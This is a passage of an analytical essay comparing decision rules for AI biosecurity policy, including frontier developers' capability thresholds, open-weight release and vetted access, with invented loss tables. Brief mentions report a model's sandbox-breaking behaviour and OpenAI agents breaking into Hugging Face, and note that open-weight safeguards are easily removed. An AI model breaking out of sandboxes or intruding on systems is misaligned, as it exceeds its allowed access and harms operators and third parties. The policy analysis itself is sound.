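Anthropic reached the same two findings for a later release, Claude Opus 5, in July. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again treats the first threshold as reached and the second as not, and the company applies the expanded biological safeguards regardless. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early testing, and that organisations can still apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic says the looser filter is as robust as the old one. Whether or not that is right, the company is plainly taking the losses from restriction into account.

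It does not give a measurable tolerable loss. The June card calls the remaining risk at the first threshold "low but still not negligible". It describes the risk for new weapons as low but higher than for any previous model, and says that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered capabilities, for instance by stealing the model. These descriptions don't specify how much more risk would be too much.

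The blogger thezvi makes this complaint about the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees that the model does not cross the second threshold, but asks what result would have. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether 30 days or a score of 5 would have changed the finding.

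The evidence behind these findings also comes largely from small exercises with people. The June card describes a trial with five teams of three and another exercise with six biologists, and groups that small will seldom rule anything out. MCNAIR pointed out this dependence on human-intensive evaluations in a review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, and noted that the newest automated test for the second threshold dated from May.

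The wording of the second threshold has also changed. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, gives the earlier version, under which a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new version, a model crosses it if it can substitute for leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic considers this a clarification, not a substantive change.

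It is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5 would have met the old test. The June card says the model could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That sounds close to "significantly helping" them, so the model might have met that part of the test. But the old test also required a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19, while the new one requires only potential catastrophic harm. A company's limit gives outsiders weak assurance if the company can reword it while testing models against it, even if every revision is sensible.

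Capability thresholds can still be reasonable despite this. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a 2025 workshop convened by RAND and NTI recommended "if–then" thresholds for cases where nobody can fully quantify the risk. They wanted specific, measurable indicators so that people can check whether the "if" condition has been met.

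### Amodei's warning

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, dated 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), contains the best-known case for treating biology as the most frightening misuse of AI. It starts from the fact that a large attack requires both ability and motive, which Amodei thinks may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably a highly educated biologist with a stable personality and a promising career, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. AI would break this correlation by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a virologist.

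He answers four objections. The first is that everything dangerous was already on Google, and he replies that practical know-how never was. The second is that models help only with theory. He replies that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The third is that society can block attacks in other ways, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. He supports mandatory screening, but only alongside safeguards on models. The fourth, which he calls the best, is that few bad actors would choose biology, because it is slow, may infect the attacker and does not suit most violent fantasies. He accepts that this could turn out to be true but considers it flimsy protection, since motives change and some terrorists are patient.

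Some of his sentences read like maximin. He writes that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". Mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules, might in the worst case destroy all life on Earth. He writes that this danger might seem unlikely but is large enough to take seriously.

The main argument, however, is about probability. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as one became widely possible, but that the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and a few years. If two million people wanted to cause a mass-casualty attack, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of succeeding in any year with AI's help, the chance of at least one success over five years would be about 63%. If the individual chance were ten times lower, the five-year chance would be 9.5%, and if it were a hundred times lower, about 1%.

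If the four-option table covered those five years, vetted access would have the lowest expected loss at both 63% and 9.5%. At 1%, physical defences and no new measures would have almost the same expected loss. Amodei's conclusion could therefore hold after a tenfold fall but not a hundredfold one, as is typical of an expected-loss argument with a large margin.

He also counts the losses that restrictions cause. The filters on some of Anthropic's models account for close to 5% of the cost of running them. He says a credible danger is enough for Anthropic to pay quite significant costs itself, but he wants more evidence before a law imposes costs on people who don't believe in the danger. He would begin with transparency requirements and add narrowly targeted rules as the risks become clearer, though he thinks the time for such rules on biological weapons may be near. He doesn't compare each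 option with the best option in each state, and he doesn't specify a tolerable loss.

His rule seems best described as expected loss, expressed in words instead of numbers. The rival reading is Gardiner's version of maximin, in which a credible threat of catastrophe justifies precautions that are easy to bear. The passages on "credible" risk and on having "no choice" fit that reading well. But his company sells access to the models, and a strict user of maximin who thought mirror life was a credible threat would struggle to justify building much more capable ones.

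### The comment in Nature

Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) are more restrained in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, a *Nature* comment by three researchers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two from RAND. They begin with Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers were testing how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. They see promise in AI for biology, but call the technology unpredictable and its risks potentially significant. They urge governments to decide faster which risks deserve the most attention and what testing and mitigation would be adequate.

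The emphasis on pandemic-scale harm looks a little like maximin, because it selects risks by how bad they could be. But the request for tests doesn't fit maximin well. Under that rule, finding that an attack is less likely changes nothing unless it removes the attack from the list of possible states. The authors seem instead to use severity to decide what to investigate first, and to leave the choice of policy until the results are in. If so, they have not yet committed to a rule for the final choice.

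### Quantifiers

Quantifiers are the easiest camp to classify because they state their rule openly. The GovAI estimate and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey both supply numbers for an expected-loss calculation. If Righetti's estimate of the increase in the probability of an epidemic were ten times smaller, the harm he attributes to AI would fall from about $100 billion a year to about $10 billion, and a policy that was worthwhile at the higher figure might not be at the lower one.

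Their numbers are easy to misuse on the second test. All six of Righetti's factors concern harm, so his $100 billion figure is the value of a perfect safeguard. Before using it to decide policy, a reader still has to subtract what a real safeguard costs and the harm it would fail to prevent.

The number an author takes from a range can also indicate their decision rule. Someone who argues from the 13% at the top of Righetti's interval, and ignores the central estimate of about 1%, is using something closer to maximin over a range of probabilities. That may be reasonable, but the author should defend it, because the best option in the table depends on which figure is used.

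### Sceptical biologists and other cautious experts

Several experts who doubt the danger also reason about probability. In Transformer, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it, and answers that most people don't want to do it. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology adds that having the skills to use a biological weapon doesn't necessarily mean wanting to. Neither expert recommends a policy in these remarks, so it would be unfair to list either as an opponent of safeguards.

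In War on the Rocks, a bioengineering researcher describes a more dismissive view, that designing viruses is so hard that AI adds nothing to what the best people can already do. The researcher names the biologists Claus Wilke and David Bellamy as dismissive and thinks this attitude leads to complacency. A critic's description is weak evidence of anyone's decision rule, so Wilke's and Bellamy's own writing would be a better basis for classifying them.

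The researcher's own argument passes the second test, because the researcher holds that the medical uses of these tools are so compelling that people must weigh them when considering restraint. The researcher also doubts that slowing the leading AI companies, or strengthening their safeguards, would do much to forestall biological threats. The tools that matter most for designing biological products are specialised models that cost a fraction as much to develop, so restrictions on chatbots would miss them. Screening synthetic DNA applies whichever tool produced the design, because an attacker still needs the DNA. The researcher is reasoning from expected loss, judging that restrictions on the leading companies would prevent little harm and that screening would prevent a good deal for the burden it imposes.

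Some sceptics may instead be following the rule of acting only on demonstrated harm. This rule is easy to confuse with minimising expected loss because both lead to inaction while the evidence is weak, but they can lead to different choices as the estimated chance of a capable attacker rises. On the table's figures, a sceptic who minimises expected loss should choose no new measures if that chance is 0.3%, but should accept physical defences if it is 3%. Someone who waits for demonstrated harm would still refuse at 3%, or at 30%, until an attack or a convincing trial had taken place.

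### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting models

Unusually, Narayanan and Kapoor openly reject probability estimates and recommend policies that help however AI develops, including those on their "no regret" list. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action.

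They describe three features that make an intervention more extraordinary: it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification has to be. They do not claim that precaution is never warranted.

They oppose limiting who may hold powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation, on both practical and political grounds. The practical objection is that the limits would not last. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, yet controlling them has still taken treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They think that open-weight models and wide access to hosted ones leave publicly available capabilities at most a few months behind the best, so restrictions can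 delay access by only a few months. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could then defeat the policy, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences.

The political argument is that restrictions would have to grow, because enforcing them would require a government to control open-weight models, then hosted ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that American officials once tried to restrict encryption software and later had to back down, and that encryption became the foundation of digital security. They challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

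For biology, they would intervene at the later steps of an attack, for example by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, using AI to assess the risk of new compounds, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures help whether or not a threat involves AI.

On the four tests, this camp would give the same advice if the probability fell tenfold, and it counts the losses from restriction more fully than any other camp. It does not compare options state by state or name a tolerable loss. Its rule is robustness in the everyday sense, combined with a presumption against burdening people who have done no harm. That presumption isn't one of the decision rules in the table, because it concerns who bears a loss and who authorised it, as well as its size.

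One can also read them as minimising expected loss while believing that restrictions prevent little. Much of their practical argument would fail if open-weight models were ten years behind instead of a few months, and someone relying on principle alone would hardly need that argument. Their political argument would still apply with the longer gap, so both readings are probably partly right.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

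Amodei's essay contains a strong reply to the case for resilience, though he did not write it as one. A pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccines and treatment require people to organise quickly and on a huge scale, so he expects much of the damage to happen before any response. Narayanan and Kapoor draw most of their evidence from cybersecurity, where defenders used the same automated tools as attackers and could repair their software. Amodei agrees that defence has better prospects there, but doubts that the same is true of biology.

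This reply is stronger against vaccines than against screening, because screening works before anything spreads. When Amodei wrote, the federal government did not require screening, and he cited a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the 1918 flu sequence. The November policy for federally funded buyers has since closed part of that gap.

Restrictions that provide a lead of only a few months may also be worthwhile. Suppose an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one after four months, and the developer then lifts its restrictions. Over a year, vetted access would cost about a third as much and prevent about a third as much harm, so its break-even point against taking no new measures would still be roughly 2.1%. A short lead weakens the case for restrictions only if their costs continue after their benefits end, as they would with a permanent licensing system.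 Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept that a short lead has value. They say that evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limits on access might help against cyberattacks in the short run.

Perhaps the most awkward reply to Narayanan and Kapoor comes from their own essay, where they admit that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is not known for doing these things well. If it fails, the practical choice is between restrictions and very little protection. They answer that better policymaking would help with every future technology, and that a country relying on restrictions will be in a worse position when they fail. That is a good reason to invest in resilience, but a weaker reason to give up restrictions before the investment arrives.

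Their argument also applies only weakly to what Anthropic and OpenAI do now. A company that filters its own model acts on anticipated harm and burdens innocent users, but it is not a government bypassing its legislature, so someone could accept the whole essay and still support voluntary vetted access.

### Disputes about rules and disputes about facts

| Camp | Stated rule | Inferred rule | Preferred policy |
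|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Be cautious when unable to rule out serious uplift | Burden of proof on those who would omit safeguards, then satisficing | Filters, with vetted access to advanced biology |
| Amodei | Take serious measures because the harm could be so severe | Expected loss, without exact numbers | Filters, transparency laws, then targeted rules; also screening |
| Pannu and colleagues | Find out which risks deserve most attention | Severity decides what to test first; no clear rule for the final choice | Faster government action on testing and mitigation |
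| Quantifiers | Compare expected losses | The same | Depends on the estimates |
| Sceptical biologists | Usually none; they point to the rarity of attacks or the difficulty of the work | Expected loss with a low probability, or waiting for demonstrated harm | Few limits on models; some favour DNA screening |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Choose policies that help however AI develops | Everyday robustness, with a presumption against burdening the innocent | Resilience, with no general limits on who may hold AI |

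We can tell the two kinds of dispute apart by asking whether both sides would agree if they accepted the same decision table and the same probability. If they would, they were arguing about facts.

Amodei and the sceptics who reason by expected loss would probably agree on the decision rule. They differ over how much AI improves an attacker's chances and whether the people it helps would want to use biology, and evidence bears on both. For example, Amodei gives Anthropic's figure of a doubling or tripling in an attacker's chances. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the pooled estimate of uplift on a typical task had an upper limit of 2.62, which allows a doubling but not a tripling. The comparison is loose, because the trial measured novices at the bench and Anthropic's figure covers several areas.

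Evidence on motive is harder to interpret. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. If the scientists intended harm, ability and motive coincide more often than Amodei's picture of the stable biologist implies, but if their research was legitimate, blocking them was one of the losses caused by restriction.

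Much of Amodei's practical disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones, which is also a factual question. Whether biological defences can ever work fast enough is another factual question.

OpenAI and a sceptic can both accept that there was no definitive evidence in July 2025 that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause biological harm. They disagree about the rule for deciding without such evidence. OpenAI treated the lack of proof as a reason to add safeguards, whereas the sceptic would leave them out until harm had been demonstrated. A better trial might settle the disagreement over one model, but it would return with the next model that nobody had tested properly.

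The political half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is also a dispute about decision rules. They object to emergency powers that bypass a legislature and to restrictions on people who have harmed nobody, for reasons that don't depend on the probability of an attack. An analyst could assign those objections a number and count it against each policy, but two people who agreed on every other figure in the table might choose very different numbers.

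## Choosing and running a rule on open-weight release and vetted access

The rules can disagree on two decisions that governments and developers face. One is whether to publish the weights of a model with strong biological abilities (open-weight release). The other is how closely to restrict those abilities in a model that stays on the developer's servers. The losses below are again invented and use the same units as before.

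### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and it also makes it very hard to apply guardrails to the model or monitor its use, as Amodei says in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic. In its 2026 study of open-weight models, RAND found that their capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were easy to remove. Publishing a model with safeguards is therefore almost the same option as publishing it without them. Even before tampering, the best open-weight model in SecureBio's tests refused fewer than half of the questions about dangerous biology. None of this evidence shows how likely it is that a capable attacker exists.

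Withholding weights also has drawbacks. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that open models are more accessible and transparent and help defenders keep up with attackers, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack. Amodei doubts that openness would favour defenders in biology, where he expects defence to be slower than attack.

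An analyst can estimate a rough upper limit on the loss from withholding a model's weights, because the developer can always publish them later and users have slightly older open models in the meantime. The loss from publishing depends on everything people later do with the model, including modifications no one has made yet, so nobody can set a credible limit on it.

### How much one developer's restraint achieves

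If other developers will soon publish an equally capable model, one developer's restraint only delays an attacker. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated this delay in May 2026. For each day since January, it took that day's best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the earlier model.

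Epoch AI warns that this may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. Other estimates are similar or slightly longer. In July, thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put that Chinese open-weight model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

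There is less evidence on biology. The nonprofit SaferAI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks it was given.

### Running the rules on open-weight release

The developer has at least four options:

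- **Release now.**
- **Release a filtered version**, trained without the most dangerous biological data, and publish the full model once a rival has published an equal one.
- **Host first**, with vetted access, and publish once a rival has published an equal model.
- **Never release.**

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, filtered cyber-related data out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit its hacking ability. The company says this cut the model's score on an internal cyber test from 90.5% to 81.0%, but nobody has independently verified the result (The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that a lower score on a test of hazardous knowledge doesn't show that a model has completely lost the ability.

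The table covers the first year after the model is ready. A capable attacker with an unrestricted model does 1,000 units of harm, spread evenly over the year. Filtering cuts that rate to 600 units a year and hosting cuts it to 300, until an open rival appears after four months and both stop working. Filtering also adds a loss of 12 units a year and hosting adds 30, and these losses end when the developer publishes the full model.

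| Option | No attacker, open rival | No attacker, no rival | Attacker, open rival | Attacker, no rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Filtered release | 4 | 12 | 871 | 612 |
| Host first | 10 | 30 | 777 | 330 |
| Never release | 30 | 30 | 797 | 330 |

Hosting first dominates never releasing, so the developer can rule out never releasing without discussing probabilities. This assumes that the rival's model is as capable in biology as the developer's. If it only looks equal on public benchmarks, publishing the weights would give attackers capabilities they didn't already have.

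Dominance also counts against a proposal to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. The Trump administration has considered action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and Amodei cites reports that some officials want this ban. He replies that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. If he is right, the ban would burden American companies without preventing any attacks, so on biological risk alone, doing nothing dominates it.

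Hosting first has the smallest worst-case loss, 777, so it is the maximin choice. It is also the minimax regret choice, with a largest regret of 30, compared with 282 for a filtered release and 670 for releasing now. Releasing now has the lowest expected loss if the probability of a capable attacker is below 3%, a filtered release does from 3% to 6%, and hosting first does above 6%. If expected loss is limited to 50 and an open rival appears after four months, the three options stay within the limit up to nearly the same probability: 5.3% for a filtered release, 5.2% for hosting first and 5.0% for releasing now.

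| Rule | Choice | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Host first | A credible attacker whom no option hinders, such as a state able to steal the weights (release now) |
| Minimax regret | Host first | Hosting costs more than about 156 a year, five times the assumed figure (filtered release) |
| Loss limit of 50 | Filtered release, narrowly | No open rival appears within the year (host first) |
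| Expected loss at 1% | Release now | The probability is above 3% (filtered release), or an attack does ten times as much harm (host first) |

As with vetted access in the last section, the four-month lag leaves the break-even probabilities unchanged but makes the choice matter less. At a probability of 10%, hosting first saves 40 units compared with releasing now if no rival appears, but only 13 if one appears after four months.

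The lag matters much more for a restriction that never expires. Never releasing has a lower expected loss than releasing now only above a threshold, which is 4.3% if no rival appears and 12.9% if one does. If the lag were seven months, the threshold would be about 7.3%. A law against publishing such models would therefore be easier to defend if it lapsed whenever equally capable models were already public.

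A single developer also cannot keep the loss from an actual attacker below 777 if a rival publishes. A government that wanted to limit that loss to 500 would need other developers to hold back too, or would need better physical defences. This is a strong reason for international coordination, which several of RAND's nine measures also need. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says it would have to include China. Without something like this, each developer can cite the others as a reason to publish, and each release gives the others another reason to do the same.

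### Gating biology in a hosted model

Someone who hosts a model can monitor its use, refuse requests and close accounts. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes rules that use these controls. It covers specialised biological tools, but the same approach could apply to a general model's biological abilities.

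| Risk level | Example | Who may use it on a server | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Broad genetic model with no laboratory validation | Everyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one virus used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same, with a reason |
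| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | The same, with a specific project |

The host's lightest check is to confirm an email address and an affiliation. It might check government identification and publications to establish a reason for access. For a specific project, it might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague. Carter and Butchello warn that such tests favour well-known institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Their interviewees wanted flexible criteria. They also argue that hosting can widen access, because users need less computing power and expertise than if they ran the model themselves.

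Developers already run tiered access schemes. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure predictor, on its servers, but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users. OpenAI supplies its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted biodefence partners, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026). Anthropic has its verification programme for life scientists. But *BioTIER* (2026) notes that little guidance exists on access for verified researchers and most policies assume a model is either public or private.

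A developer can limit the loss from gating by loosening the gate, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Closing an account can limit some of the harm from misuse, but the developer can't take back what the user has already learned. Other losses are harder to bound. Someone might steal the weights, which would turn a hosted model into an open one. Nobody counts the scientists who never apply because they expect a refusal.

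Identity checks work poorly against an attacker with real credentials. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, so a state with such an attacker belongs in the table.

| Option | No attacker | Attacker without credentials | Attacker with credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Light check of affiliation | 8 | 308 | 908 |
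| Strict check of identity and purpose | 15 | 265 | 615 |
| Filter for everyone | 60 | 310 | 310 |

In the two middle rows, a filter still applies to users who haven't passed the check. If one attacker in ten has credentials, the strict check lets through 285 units on average, the same as vetted access does in the original table.

Maximin and minimax regret both select the filter for everyone, which has a worst loss of 310 and a largest regret of 60. If the developer could show that no attacker would have credentials, both rules would select the strict check instead.

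The universal filter almost never has the lowest expected loss, because the chance of a capable attacker with credentials would have to exceed about 13%. If one attacker in ten has credentials, having no gate is best when the probability of an attacker is below about 1.3%, the light check is best up to 9.3%, and the strict check is best above that. If expected loss must stay within 50 units, the strict check narrowly beats the light one, because it tolerates an attacker probability of up to 12.3%, against 11.7%. The light check would win if the strict check added 17 units of loss instead of 15, so the choice depends on how much paperwork the strict check creates for legitimate scientists, which needs to be established.

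The universal filter may also be weaker than the table assumes. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that keyword filters and output screening are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. It proposes checking customers in three tiers instead, inspired by banks' anti-money-laundering rules. If this is right, the filter would have a smaller advantage over the strict check when the attacker has credentials.

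### Four questions for picking a rule

**Are the bounds on the probability credible?** If everyone accepts that the probability of a capable attacker is below 3%, releasing the weights has the lower expected loss, even if people disagree on the exact figure. The bounds are weak for open models because few developers test them thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. Guerra told Axios in August that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, but that is weak evidence about the next model. For a hosted model, records of what people ask can improve the estimate over time, though only for attackers who use it.

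If the bounds are not credible, minimax regret is usually a better choice than expected loss.

**Are all the serious options included?** *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects to debates that offer only "open" or "closed", and the four-option release table would be misleading without its two middle rows. The gating table omits a serious option. *ABC-Bench* (2026) suggests withholding the ability to evade DNA screening from everyone, while giving vetted users tiered access to some other sensitive abilities.

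Suppose adding such a block to the strict check raises its cost to 20 and halves the harm a credentialed attacker can do, from 600 to 300. The strict check's losses become 20, 270 and 320. Minimax regret now selects it, because its largest regret is 20, compared with 60 for the universal filter. Maximin still selects the universal filter because its worst loss is 10 units lower, even though its loss is 40 units higher if there is no attacker.

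Because of menu dependence, expected loss or a loss limit is safer than minimax regret while the list is still changing.

Nobody with the authority to impose a limit on tolerable loss has yet set one for open-weight release or vetted access. A developer that sets its own limit has an interest in choosing one its product can meet. Developers' existing capability thresholds are not stated as amounts of loss. The mandatory tests that Amodei supports would need a pass mark, so a legislature that adopted them would have to decide, at least indirectly, how much risk to tolerate.

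Expected loss suits decisions that will be revisited, because an error need not last long. A developer can change an access gate within weeks, and Carter and Butchello expect the guidance on risk levels and user checks to change as people learn more. Publishing weights is different because a developer can move from hosting a model to releasing its weights, but not back.

An ordinary decision table leaves out the value of being able to change course. Suppose the probability of a capable attacker is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and no open rival appears during the year. If the developer must choose once, a filtered release has an expected loss of 42, hosting all year 45 and releasing the full model now 50. If better tests will reveal the true probability after four months, the developer can host until then, release the full model if the probability is 1%, and keep hosting if it is 9%. This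 plan has an expected loss of 37.3. Starting with a filtered release and publishing the full model if the probability is 1% has a higher expected loss, 39.3, because the developer can't withdraw the filtered version if the probability is 9%.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Are the bounds on the probability credible? | Expected loss, checked at both ends of the range | Minimax regret, or a loss limit |
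| Does the menu include every serious option? | Minimax regret is safer to use | Expected loss, or a loss limit |
| Has someone with authority set a tolerable loss? | A loss limit | Expected loss, or minimax regret |
| Will anyone revisit the decision? | Expected loss, with a date for review | Minimax regret, or maximin if the precaution is cheap |

For open-weight release, three things favour minimax regret: the bounds are weak, there is no agreed limit, and a release cannot be withdrawn. Minimax regret leads to hosting first. Maximin gives the same answer, and so does expected loss for anyone who puts the probability of a capable attacker above 6%, so these people don't need to agree on which rule to use.

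This conclusion depends heavily on what bounds, if any, the committee trusts. If it trusts a range of 0.1% to 5% and expects an open rival after four months, minimax regret over that range selects releasing now, with a largest expected regret of 2.7, against 3.9 for a filtered release and 9.8 for hosting first. If an attack would do ten times as much harm, the rule selects hosting first over the same range. The committee would do better to investigate how large an attack could be, and whether 5% is the ceiling, than to debate minimax regret.

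For gating, expected loss is the natural choice of rule because the developer can revisit the decision and will probably think of more options. But a range of 0.1% to 5% includes 1.3%, where the light check breaks even with no gate, so expected loss alone doesn't determine which option is best. If one attacker in ten has credentials, the light check has the lowest expected loss at the top of the range, 26 units, and the smallest maximum expected regret across the range, 7.4 units. Maximin and minimax regret over the range therefore both select the light check, so the developer can adopt it without choosing between the two rules.
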